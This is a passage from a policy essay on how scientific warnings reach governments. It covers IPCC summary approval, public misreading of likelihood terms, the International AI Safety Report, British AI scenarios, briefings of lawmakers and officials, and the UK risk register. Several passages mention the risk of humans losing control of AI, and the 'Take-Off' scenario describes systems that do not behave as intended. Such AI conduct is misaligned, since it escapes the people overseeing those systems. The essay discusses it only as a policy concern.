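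The last stage is approval, which usually takes a week. Delegates go through the summary line by line while the authors sit on a podium and answer objections. If a few delegations dislike a sentence, they may join the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many do, the chair sends them to a contact group, a formal side meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. Because the summary has to match the chapters, delegates can't in practice rewrite a finding without the authors' consent, but nor can the authors keep a sentence that a government refuses to accept. The rules allow a footnote recording the disagreement, but governments dislike being named this way, so everyone may agree to delete the passage instead.

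The chapters go through an easier test called acceptance. Governments agree that the material is comprehensive, objective and balanced, but they don't discuss its wording. According to the IPCC (2024), authors may then make only minor edits and the changes needed to keep the chapters consistent with the summary, and they must list those consistency changes in writing.

### What the governments removed in Berlin

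In April 2014, delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on reducing emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records the argument almost sentence by sentence. The draft stated that greenhouse gas emissions grew faster between 2000 and 2010 than in any of the previous three decades. China and Canada doubted that this was accurate, and Saudi Arabia and India wanted a longer period. The agreed version was that emissions had continued to increase since 1970 "with larger absolute decadal increases toward the end of this period". This keeps the trend, and a later sentence gives the growth rates (2.2% a year against 1.3%), but a busy reader would have understood the draft sooner.

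Other findings kept more of their content. Saudi Arabia proposed removing the words "fossil fuels" from a sentence on what had caused the growth in emissions. The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, warned that the press would report that a few countries had suppressed a headline finding. The final text still attributes about 78% of the increase to fossil fuel combustion and industrial processes.

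The clearest loss was a set of charts that sorted countries into four World Bank income groups to show how emissions differed between rich and poor countries and how quickly they were growing. The authors explained that income was the most important determinant of a country's emissions among the indicators they had assessed. Several developing countries objected that income didn't "capture history", that a classification based on one date would bias the results, and that policymakers would use the summary in the coming negotiations on a new climate agreement. The authors replied that the groups were only a way of presenting data, but the objecting countries had a point about how others would use them.

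A contact group argued about this over three days. The authors offered to confine the word "income" to a footnote on method, but some countries still refused. On Friday evening a co-chair proposed deleting four figures, three based on income groups and one on regions, and the plenary agreed. The contact group then failed to find wording for the accompanying text, so two paragraphs and part of a third were cut too. Some governments wanted at least to keep the summary's references to the chapters containing the income data. Others opposed even that, and the plenary removed the references, leaving the data only in the full report.

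The same night, another contact group took up the section on international cooperation, which was based on a chapter that Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had helped lead. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, Stavins (2014) wrote that the group started at about eleven o'clock, had two hours, and could agree only by deleting almost 75% of the text. Many of the delegates introduced themselves as negotiators in the United Nations climate talks, so they were approving an assessment of their own work. Stavins called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest, but he didn't blame the delegates personally, since they were doing what their governments had sent them to do.

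Stavins's co-chairs conceded the deletions. In a reply published as IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), they pointed out that the authors had agreed to the final text and that the chapters were unchanged. Stavins accepted the second point and urged people to read the chapters. The unchanged chapters protect the scientific record but are of limited help to a minister, because the summary became thinnest on income groups and the record of past agreements, which bear directly on who should cut emissions and how.

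Authors do have some power. De Pryck recounts that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report, which combines the three volumes. The authors threatened to resign, and one of them, the philosopher John Broome, recalled that the delegates suddenly became more cooperative. Authors probably couldn't make this threat more than once or twice in a week.

### What approval buys

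In return, a government that has approved every line finds it hard to dispute the text later. In 2009 Pachauri told a United Nations climate summit that governments had approved the latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". De Pryck also thinks most of the delegates' comments make the summary clearer, because they make abstract statements more concrete. Campaigners have since used the summaries as evidence in court.

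This is an improvement on 1983, when Reagan's science adviser could choose the more comfortable of two official American reports. But approval commits a government to less than Pachauri suggested. In 2018 the Trump administration approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, then added a statement to the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year, at the United Nations climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report because they worried that others would use it to demand stronger action.

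The method also depends on governments taking part. *Strength in collaboration* records that American researchers, including Katherine Calvin of NASA, a working group co-chair, were absent when the panel met in China in February 2025 to agree the outline of its next assessment. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. Under the panel's procedures any member of the United Nations is a member of the panel, so a later president could presumably send delegates again without a new treaty. But a government that takes no part in approving the next summary can reject it without contradicting anything it agreed to.

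Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that the remaining governments had again failed to agree on a timeline for the next reports. They approved only enough to let work continue in 2026. Part of the dispute was about including developing countries, and both camps said they wanted to give them a fuller role.

### What readers make of "very likely"

The panel expresses certainty in two ways. It assigns each finding a level of confidence, from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. When it can quantify a finding, it also uses a likelihood term with a fixed meaning. Each report includes a table of these terms, in which "likely" means a probability above 66% and "virtually certain" means one above 99%.

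The IPCC's likelihood terms let scientists who differ slightly endorse the same sentence, but they are less exact than they look. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the panel calculates them with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. He thinks a likelihood term expresses only how well the evidence fits a claim under some scoring method. A minister is unlikely to notice this distinction.

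Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how people read the panel's probability terms. They recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, about 60% of them students, and showed them thirteen sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to mark the probability they thought the report's writers intended, and gave the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the words. Another could open the panel's table defining the terms at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, and one of these got narrower ranges than the panel uses.

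| Term | What the panel means | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The volunteers' readings of "very likely" varied widely, although the medians make the problem look small. A quarter of the volunteers took the term to mean less than 70%. Even among those who could consult the table, only 6% gave a range that lay entirely above 90%. Printing numbers in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%.

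Volunteers misunderstood "very unlikely" the most, though the wording of the test may have exaggerated the problem. To get enough examples, the researchers changed some of the panel's sentences, and one became a claim that heatwaves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. Some volunteers may have lost track of the negatives.

A much larger study in 2014 tested eight sentences on 25 samples of people, in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results from almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Including numbers in the text again brought readings closer to the intended meanings, and also made them more alike across languages.

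Budescu wants the panel to print numbers every time and to redraw its boundaries to match ordinary speech. The case for printing numbers is stronger than the case for new boundaries. His team derived new boundaries from American answers and tested them on the Australian and British ones. About 40% of readings fell within the new definitions, compared with 26% under the panel's own. Some of that gain must be automatic, because the new bands for the extreme terms are wider and so take in more readings.

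The volunteers were members of the public, whereas a minister may have a science adviser who knows the table by heart. But the table often doesn't reach the minister. An official who condenses the summary into two pages will probably copy "very likely" and leave out the definition, which puts the minister in much the same position as the volunteers who saw only words.

### Do assessments understate the danger?

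In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to choose the less alarming estimate. They pointed to several effects of warming that the panel had underpredicted, and examined how scientists had assessed Arctic ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They attributed the tendency to the norms of science, which reward restraint and make dramatic results look suspect. In their view, critics who accused climate scientists of alarmism were wrong about the direction of the bias.

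They acknowledged that overprediction also happens, though less often. But a few striking cases can't show a bias, because some forecasts in any large set will turn out too low. A proper test would list all the forecasts in advance and compare each outcome with the forecast's stated range. The 1965 forecast of carbon dioxide would count against the thesis, since the outcome fell inside the range. Restraint may also be worth some loss of accuracy if it keeps governments listening, although nobody has measured that trade-off.

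The Berlin session and the Budescu experiments suggest that a warning can weaken after the scientists have finished, though they don't settle whether scientists are too cautious. Governments in Berlin removed material that was awkward for them, and readers in the experiments took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended. Readers make the opposite mistake with small chances of very large harm, taking them to be more likely than intended. One sentence in the 2009 experiment was that an abrupt change in the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century was "very unlikely", meaning under 10%. Volunteers who saw no numbers typically read that term as about one chance in three. A minister who reads these terms the same way could worry too little about a heatwave and too much about a change in ocean circulation.

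### The International AI Safety Report

Governments chose a different arrangement for AI. Those at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide its secretariat. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and a team of over 30 wrote the text.

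More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated members of the report's advisory panel. When the IPCC approves a summary, an objection from a single government can hold up a sentence, whereas this panel's members only give technical comments, which the writers use "where appropriate". The writers had full discretion over the content and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it, so no delegation could have removed a chart. But no government has agreed to the findings either. According to a disclaimer, the report may not represent the views of the chair or of the governments that supported it.

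The countries listed as nominating panel members include China, India and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States, where several of the companies whose systems the report assesses are based. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the industry reviewers, alongside a longer list of civil society groups. The companies' involvement probably helps with accuracy, and it lets them say they were consulted. But critics could object that the firms commented on a description of their own risks, which is roughly the trade-off between fairness and credibility that Cash and colleagues described.

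The report is much quicker than the IPCC's. The February edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and the team issues shorter interim updates between editions. The second edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its stated aim is to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma by setting out what is known and where the gaps are.

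No line-by-line procedure forces experts who disagree to settle on common wording in this report. Bengio and colleagues write, for instance, that it is plausible for AI development up to 2030 to slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. They note that shortages of data or energy, for example, could slow it, while AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. For this edition they also added scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The sentence on 2030 describes a divided field fairly, but it is harder for a minister to use than the IPCC's summary because it gives no odds for any of the three outcomes.

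The United Nations General Assembly established its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and must write a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. The panel's remit is wider than that of Bengio's team, who say they narrowed their scope partly so that the two would complement each other. If the two assessments ever differ on how urgent the problem is, governments could still choose between them, as Reagan's adviser could in 1983.

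### Five futures for British officials

The British government also produces scenarios, or descriptions of possible futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, contains five. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but the wide availability of powerful systems causes considerable disruption. Progress continues at its current pace in both "Augmented Growth", where workers adapt and the economy booms, and "Transformation Economy", where many workers lose their jobs and most of the profits go overseas. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and systems that don't behave as intended pose severe risks.

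The office built the scenarios from six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how well people can control it and how far countries cooperate. It followed the method of an earlier set, which more than seventy experts helped to develop in 2023. For that set, five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, which left thirteen, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. Selection therefore doesn't indicate how probable a scenario is, and the office explicitly declines to estimate that.

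Departments are meant to test a policy against all five scenarios and see where it fails. A training scheme that works in "Augmented Growth" may be useless in "Transformation Economy". This avoids the need to agree on a single estimate, and it suits officials who have to plan before the evidence is in. But nothing obliges a minister to take the worst case seriously. Someone who dislikes "Take-Off" can call it one possibility among five and prepare for "Slow Burn". The office does draw some conclusions that hold across all five, including that AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential" harms without government intervention.

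The two AI documents also give different figures for the length of task that AI agents can complete, because they use different standards of reliability. Bengio and colleagues write that agents can reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Four months later, the Government Office for Science cited a figure of twelve hours from the research group METR, for tasks that the best model completes only about half the time. A minister's two-page brief might not explain this difference, and the figures could then seem to contradict each other.

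### Have ministers used them?

The climate panel's findings have a visible path into government. A standing advisory body in the United Nations climate talks discusses them, although De Pryck notes that countries rarely agree easily on which conclusions matter most or what to do with them in a decision. There is much less evidence about individual ministers, and a summary that has passed through negotiators is hard to link to any one person's change of mind.

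The AI report has forewords by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, his Indian counterpart. Both praise it as a tool for policymakers, and Narayan announced that the India AI Impact Summit would showcase it. A minister can sign a foreword without having read the chapters, so this is better evidence of political support than of use. The British scenarios cite the report, which shows at least that it reached the officials who brief ministers. The Government Office for Science writes that departments across government have used an earlier set of scenarios to stress-test policies, and that demand for that set is regular. This is the office's account of its own work, and its foreword doesn't name a policy that changed as a result.

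## Do private briefings change officials' minds?

Unlike a written report, a private briefing lets a minister who is told that a danger is "very likely" ask how sure the scientists are, who disagrees with them and whether a decision could wait until after the budget. The expert can also relate the answers to that minister's own job, which is impossible in a text written for 195 governments.

Private briefings make it easier for officials to ask questions that few politicians would ask at a press conference. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings she held for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most powerful AI systems. British lawmakers and their staff told her they welcomed a setting for "silly questions".

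A briefing's influence also depends on the standing of the person who gives it. Press's single page reached Carter in 1977 because Press was his science adviser, and the same page from a stranger would probably not have reached him. But a conversation leaves less of a public record than a report does. Often only the expert and the official know what was said, and the expert has a reason to remember the conversation as decisive.

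### Tickell and Thatcher

Many people credit the British diplomat Crispin Tickell with persuading Margaret Thatcher to speak out about climate change. Tickell had taught himself climate science, spent a year at Harvard in the mid-1970s, and published a book, *Climatic Change and World Affairs*, in 1977. By 1988 he was Britain's ambassador to the United Nations. On 27 September that year, Thatcher told the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, that people might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". Few heads of government had yet given climate change so much prominence.

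The best evidence for this is Thatcher's memoir, *The Downing Street Years* (1993). She credited Tickell with first suggesting a major speech on the subject, but not with forming her opinion of it. She chose the Royal Society as the audience and spent two weekends on the draft with George Guise, who advised her on science in Downing Street.

She had other reasons to take the subject seriously. She had a chemistry degree, and after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 she followed the evidence closely. Hansen's testimony had been front-page news three months before her speech.

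An earlier briefing had failed. The historian Jon Agar recounts that John Ashworth, chief scientist of the government's central policy staff, raised climate change with Thatcher soon after she became prime minister in 1979. Ashworth remembered her asking, incredulously, whether he wanted her to worry about the weather. By the time Tickell spoke to her, the science had improved, the ozone hole had appeared and Thatcher had won two more elections, so his skill as a briefer may not be the only reason he succeeded.

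The memoir supports only the modest claim that Thatcher might not have given that speech that autumn without Tickell. Showing that he changed her mind would require a record of what she believed before and after they talked. Her views also changed later, and in *Statecraft* (2002) she attacked what she saw as climate alarmism and the expensive remedies that went with it.

### What happened when researchers briefed mayors

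Researchers have measured how a briefing affects officials' beliefs and decisions, though never with a prime minister. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments in Brazil with the help of a national confederation of municipalities. The experiments covered 2,150 municipalities, of which 1,818 were in the test of whether a briefing changes policy. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable power over local policy, so their position is a little like that of a head of government.

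The 1,818 mayors in the study were all going to a convention in Brasília in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a session on raising tax revenue. An experienced local instructor spoke for half an hour about letters that remind people to pay their taxes and about studies of how well they work. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder had increased compliance by 10%. The mayors then had fifteen minutes for questions and took away a printed summary.

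Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and they were younger and better educated than the others. To keep this from skewing the results, the researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't. They then scaled up the difference to account for the invited mayors who didn't come.

Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of the uninvited municipalities were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. This is a large effect for a 45-minute session, but the standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Averaged over all invited municipalities, whether or not their mayors attended, the gain was only about four points.

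Tax officials gave almost the same estimate as the mayors, which makes it less likely that the mayors exaggerated to please the interviewers. The tax officials' beliefs about the letters were also closer to the research findings in municipalities whose mayor had attended than in uninvited ones, which suggests that the mayors passed on what they had heard.

Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose an easy policy. Reminder letters are cheap, offend few people and bring in money. The researchers also couldn't rule out that a plain recommendation, without evidence, would have worked just as well. This matters for warnings because if mayors were responding to the confidence of a reputable speaker, they might have responded the same way to bad advice.

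The other experiment measured beliefs more closely. In private, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, used a tablet to estimate how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. Many then saw the result of a real study. On average they moved about a third of the way from their first estimate towards the study's figure, although roughly a quarter didn't move at all. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones. They were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn a result, so a lack of interest doesn't explain why they hadn't known it already.

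### Good news, bad news and uncertainty

Warnings of slow-onset risks carry bad news, usually with wide margins of error. Officials who discount unwelcome findings, or who can't tell a firm estimate from a shaky one, will respond badly to them even when the briefer is excellent. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested for both problems among 400 people recruited at development bank workshops, at the banks' headquarters and by email. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly mid-level government staff, and the rest were researchers and aid officials.

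Participants first spread probabilities over the possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results that were better or worse than they had expected, and gave their probabilities again. The researchers summarised each change with a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate)

Someone with a k of 0 ignores the evidence, and someone with a k of 1 adopts it completely. If an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 points, sees a result of 4 and revises the estimate to 3, then k is 0.5. Under the standard theory of rational learning, k should equal the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the evidence. People should therefore move further when they were unsure to begin with and when the new evidence is precise.

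Participants changed their views more in response to good news than to bad news. The difference in k was about 0.17 when the researchers kept answers in or near the range from 0 to 1. When they kept only answers within that range, the difference fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Only 55% of the answers were within the range, which suggests that many participants found the task confusing or were following some other rule.

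The evidence on uncertainty was noisier still. People seemed to treat precise and imprecise results more alike than they should have, at least in some versions of the analysis. They responded better when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw an equivalent margin of error. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did but were more confident in their first estimates.

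In a simulation based on these results, someone who read six new studies would expect a gain of 4.5 points, while a perfectly rational reader would expect 4.1. The first reader's range of plausible gains would also be 31% too narrow. These errors are small, but Vivalt and Coville note that senior officials often have no time to read research and depend on briefings from people like the study's participants. A minister may therefore receive an estimate that is already slightly too optimistic and too certain.

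The Brazilian officials showed no such preference for good news. They saw real studies, while the workshop participants saw invented ones, and the researchers measured beliefs differently in the two groups, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a cabinet minister.

Neither study involved a catastrophe or a danger decades away. A minister cannot check a forecast for 2060 the way a mayor can see within a year whether the letters are bringing in money. In both studies, the good news was that a programme worked, which people who work on aid programmes have reason to hope for. Assuming that they also play down the risk of floods would be a guess.

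The nearest evidence on a slow-onset risk comes from people who weren't officials. Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2016), in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, found that those who strongly believed in man-made warming changed their views far more when told that temperatures might rise further than expected than when told they might rise less. Those who doubted it showed the opposite pattern. If politicians behave the same way, a briefing on new climate evidence could push two ministers who already disagree about warming further apart.

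### Seventy British lawmakers

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez of ControlAI, usually with a colleague, briefed more than 70 British lawmakers from several parties on a catastrophic risk from AI. Just over a third were in the House of Commons, a similar share in the Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most knew AI only from occasionally using a chatbot. Members of the Commons typically had three to five staff, who were busy with constituents' problems, so nobody in the office had time to study AI.

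García Martínez first shows lawmakers a 2023 statement that calls the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, then lets them read the list of signatories, which includes Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies. She starts with the statement because she thinks a policy adviser lacks the authority to claim convincingly that AI might cause human extinction. She then explains how developers build these systems and why they might lose control of them, keeping technical detail to a minimum so that lawmakers can repeat the argument in their own words.

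About one in three of the lawmakers briefed, some two dozen people, publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledges the extinction risk from AI and asks for regulation of the most advanced systems. ControlAI had been told at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

The figure is weaker evidence that the briefings changed anyone's mind. It is an advocate's own count, and no comparison group of lawmakers received the same request without a meeting. Lawmakers who accepted an invitation to discuss the threat from AI were presumably more receptive than those who never replied, and some may have already agreed with the campaign. Others may have signed because a polite visitor asked them to, though García Martínez says she looks for actions such as signing because lawmakers are too courteous to criticise a briefing to her face.

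Backbenchers also give up very little by signing. Hjort and colleagues checked whether municipalities were sending letters more than a year later, and the equivalent here would be a vote, an amendment or a budget line. ControlAI's figure measures legislators' public support, which might lead to those things but is not a change in policy.

Policymakers may be harder to persuade. A European campaigner who regularly meets ministers' advisers wrote in 2026 that most of these conversations start from a very low level of understanding. He roughly estimated that at least a third of the policymakers he had met at international forums had never properly encountered the idea that developers might lose control of an AI system. He had hoped that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, would change this. It made advisers more willing to talk about cyberattacks, but they tended not to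 discuss other risks, and some asked whether it was all hype. He concluded that a single half-hour meeting achieves almost nothing and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people.

He runs an organisation that does this work, and his conclusion also supports funding more of it. But unlike ControlAI's figure, his evidence is mostly of failure, which he had less reason to invent.

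### A lecture for the Politburo

Since the early 2000s the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership body, has held regular collective study sessions at which an outside expert usually lectures and the party leader then speaks. The April 2025 session was about AI. According to the official announcement, the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) records that Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

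In this setting, the whole leadership hears the same lecture, so an expert doesn't need a friend in the leader's office or an email that happens to get read. Officials further down learn from the published summary that the subject now matters to the people above them. A British campaigner who meets lawmakers one at a time can't produce that effect.

The April 2025 lecture may not have changed anyone's mind, because the leadership may well have been endorsing a position that officials had already reached. In February 2025, the government had published a national emergency plan that listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A national standards committee had released draft guidance on responding to AI emergencies in December 2024. A few months before that, the prominent Chinese experts Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan had signed an international statement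 urging governments to prepare for such emergencies.

The endorsement may still have been useful. A government white paper on national security soon repeated the call for a rapid response to risks from new technologies, and the standards committee issued its final guidance in September. But Zhang and colleagues describe China's measures for preventing AI catastrophes as underdeveloped. The party also chooses both the topic and the lecturer, so it may never invite an expert with an unwelcome warning.

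### Access or accuracy?

Critics say private briefings reward people who are well connected and persuasive, whether or not they are right. The Marshall Institute's physicists briefed the White House very successfully in 1989, though they were probably wrong about the sun's role in global warming. Reviewers can't correct what is said in a private conversation, and rivals may not find out that it took place. Skilled briefers also learn to leave out whatever makes a listener hesitate, often starting with the uncertainty.

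Access is also very unequal. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12 and academics had one. Several of the lawmakers García Martínez met told her that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI. Hjort and colleagues raise the same worry about policymakers in general, who may face many interested parties, each presenting its own selection of evidence.

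Defenders of briefings reply that officials won't read a report unless someone promotes it. The Brazilian experiment supports them fairly well. Good studies of reminder letters had been available for years, and the letters cost little, yet two-thirds of the uninvited municipalities weren't sending them. The mayors needed someone to show them the research. Lawmakers with few staff are no better placed to read a long scientific assessment.

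But needing a champion doesn't guarantee getting an honest one, and the experiment can't settle that concern because the instructor presented sound research. The objection is strongest when an official hears a claim that nobody outside the room can examine. It is weaker when the briefer is explaining a published assessment, because an adviser can check the relevant chapter later to see what the briefer left out.

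Some warnings about AI already spread this way. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, cited the first International AI Safety Report when he said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. García Martínez now lists both Kyle's speech and the report among the authorities to mention to lawmakers. Lawmakers can check these sources, but one who hears the same warning from a campaigner, a minister and a newspaper may think that three independent sources agree, when all three relied on the report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired.

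## What happens to a warning inside government agencies?

A civil servant who notices a danger usually can't meet with the prime minister about it. The warning has to go through agency channels, where colleagues, other departments and political appointees may all change it before anyone senior reads it.

### From draft to agenda

A warning starts as an analyst's draft. In 2019 Rod Schoonover, a former chemistry professor, wrote twelve pages on climate change and national security for the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, a US intelligence agency. In *Statement for the Record*, Schoonover (2019) reminded Congress that intelligence agencies do not advocate particular policies, on climate change or anything else. This convention protects analysts from suspicion of lobbying, but it means they may pass on a warning without a proposed response, which someone else then has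 to supply.

Other offices then read the text, comment on it and either agree or object, a process called clearance. The Los Angeles Times' *Disputes Hinder Action on World Warming Trend* reports that the Office of Management and Budget, the US president's budget office, routinely checks officials' written testimony to Congress for consistency with the administration's policy. Clearance can be useful, because a second office may catch a wrong figure or know something the analyst doesn't. But each office also looks for whatever might embarrass it or commit it to spending money, and few have any reason to make a warning sharper.

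Some officials see clearance mainly as a way to keep the government consistent. Philip Cooney had edited climate reports as chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality under George W. Bush. In 2007 he told a House committee that he had only recommended changes, through normal review between agencies. Government Executive's *Ex-Bush aide defends changes to global warming reports* (2007) quotes his aim as "to align executive branch reports" with administration policies. That aim makes sense for a report on what the government intends to do, but much less for one on how fast the world is warming.

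A gatekeeper can also add or remove a recommendation, as Schlesinger did in 1977 when he advised Carter not to get involved. In May 1989 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency and senior State Department officials wanted American delegates in Geneva to propose an international convention on global warming. White House and budget officials blocked the plan, arguing that nobody had yet calculated its eventual cost. The delegates could still discuss the evidence but had no response to propose.

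Even a warning that every office has cleared must compete with emergencies for time. In 2025 the British government merged its team for long-term resilience with its crisis team to form the COBR Directorate, named after the Cabinet Office briefing rooms where ministers meet in an emergency. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published that July, lists the events the government had to respond to over the previous year: droughts, storms, two attacks in Manchester and London, outbreaks of meningitis and hantavirus, a war in the Middle East and record June heat. The merger may help long-term planners learn from emergencies, but it also puts them in the same directorate as people who face a new one every month or two.

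### How a danger gets onto the British register

Britain publishes enough about its system to show where a warning about a slow-onset risk can be lost. Officials compile a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. Each risk has a lead department, which must identify the danger and make sure that someone plans for it.

The department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after highly unlikely variations are excluded. It then estimates how likely that scenario is and how much damage it would do across seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services and the environment. Panels of outside experts with independent chairs challenge the result. The 2026 edition contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

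The choice of scenario matters because departments plan for the event it describes. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains that earlier editions based the pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, on the assumption that a plan for influenza would also work for other diseases that spread easily through the air. After COVID-19, officials rewrote the scenario to cover a wider range of diseases. A risk can therefore be on the register, with a high score and an assigned owner, and still surprise the people who planned for it.

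Slow-onset risks have trouble reaching senior decision-makers, partly because the risk register covers five years at most. Suppose specialists give an important fishery a 40% chance of collapsing by 2055, but almost no chance of collapsing before 2035. The register would place the collapse in its lowest band of likelihood. That score would be accurate, but it would give a minister no reason to act while action might still work. In 2023 officials lengthened the period for non-malicious risks to five years because they felt confident assessing them that far ahead. The change was sensible for floods but would barely affect the fishery's score.

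The other obstacle is deciding which department is responsible for a risk. Because each risk has a lead department, Parliament knows whom to question about flood defences. But the loss of the world's forests and fisheries affects farming, trade, foreign policy and defence, and each department could reasonably regard it as mainly another's job. The risk could then go without a plan even if nobody decided to ignore it.

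The Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of the 2023 edition to make the register as useful as possible to emergency planners. It thought chronic risks needed a separate process, which it was still setting up. That was fair, since emergency planners can do little about an ageing population. But the public version of that process did not appear for almost two years. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained in 2023 that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers did not know what to do about it. He wanted an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023).

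### What the Chronic Risks Analysis added

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 is a separate document on slow-onset risks. It groups 26 risks into seven themes: security, technology, geopolitics, environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. The UK Government (2025) described it as a version of an internal, classified document and said it had published this version so that businesses and local planners could use it too.

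The UK's Chronic Risks Analysis maps how chronic risks make acute ones more likely or more serious. Climate change leads to floods and wildfires, and competition for critical minerals could lead to an attack on an ally outside NATO. Through these links, a slow-onset risk can enter the main register. In October 2025 Jarvis told Parliament that officials were "encouraged" to consider chronic risks when updating it. By July 2026 the UK Government was telling risk owners that they must show how chronic risks worsen acute events. The stricter wording is a real improvement if departments enforce it. But it covers only the part of a slow danger that might produce an emergency within five years, so climate change enters the register as worse floods and not as a danger in its own right.

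The analysis commits the government to very little. The UK Government says the remedies it lists are examples and "may not represent current government policy". One of the 26 risks, the use of end-to-end encryption, is listed without analysis because officials were still reviewing it. Ministers plan to publish a new edition before this Parliament ends, which could be as late as 2029.

### The question about losing control of AI

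The British system, for example, has recognised the danger that people could lose control of AI but has not placed it on the national register. On 20 February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied five days later that the existing register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covered it. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss of control, but he did not promise to add that risk to the national register.

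Jarvis's answer shows that the warning had reached government and that a department had taken charge of it. But the scenario has no public score beside pandemics and power cuts, where ministers in other departments would see it. This may also affect preparation, because officials test the country's readiness against reasonable worst-case scenarios and would probably not test for a danger without one. The classified assessment may contain more than the public register, although Jarvis referred only to the science department's list.

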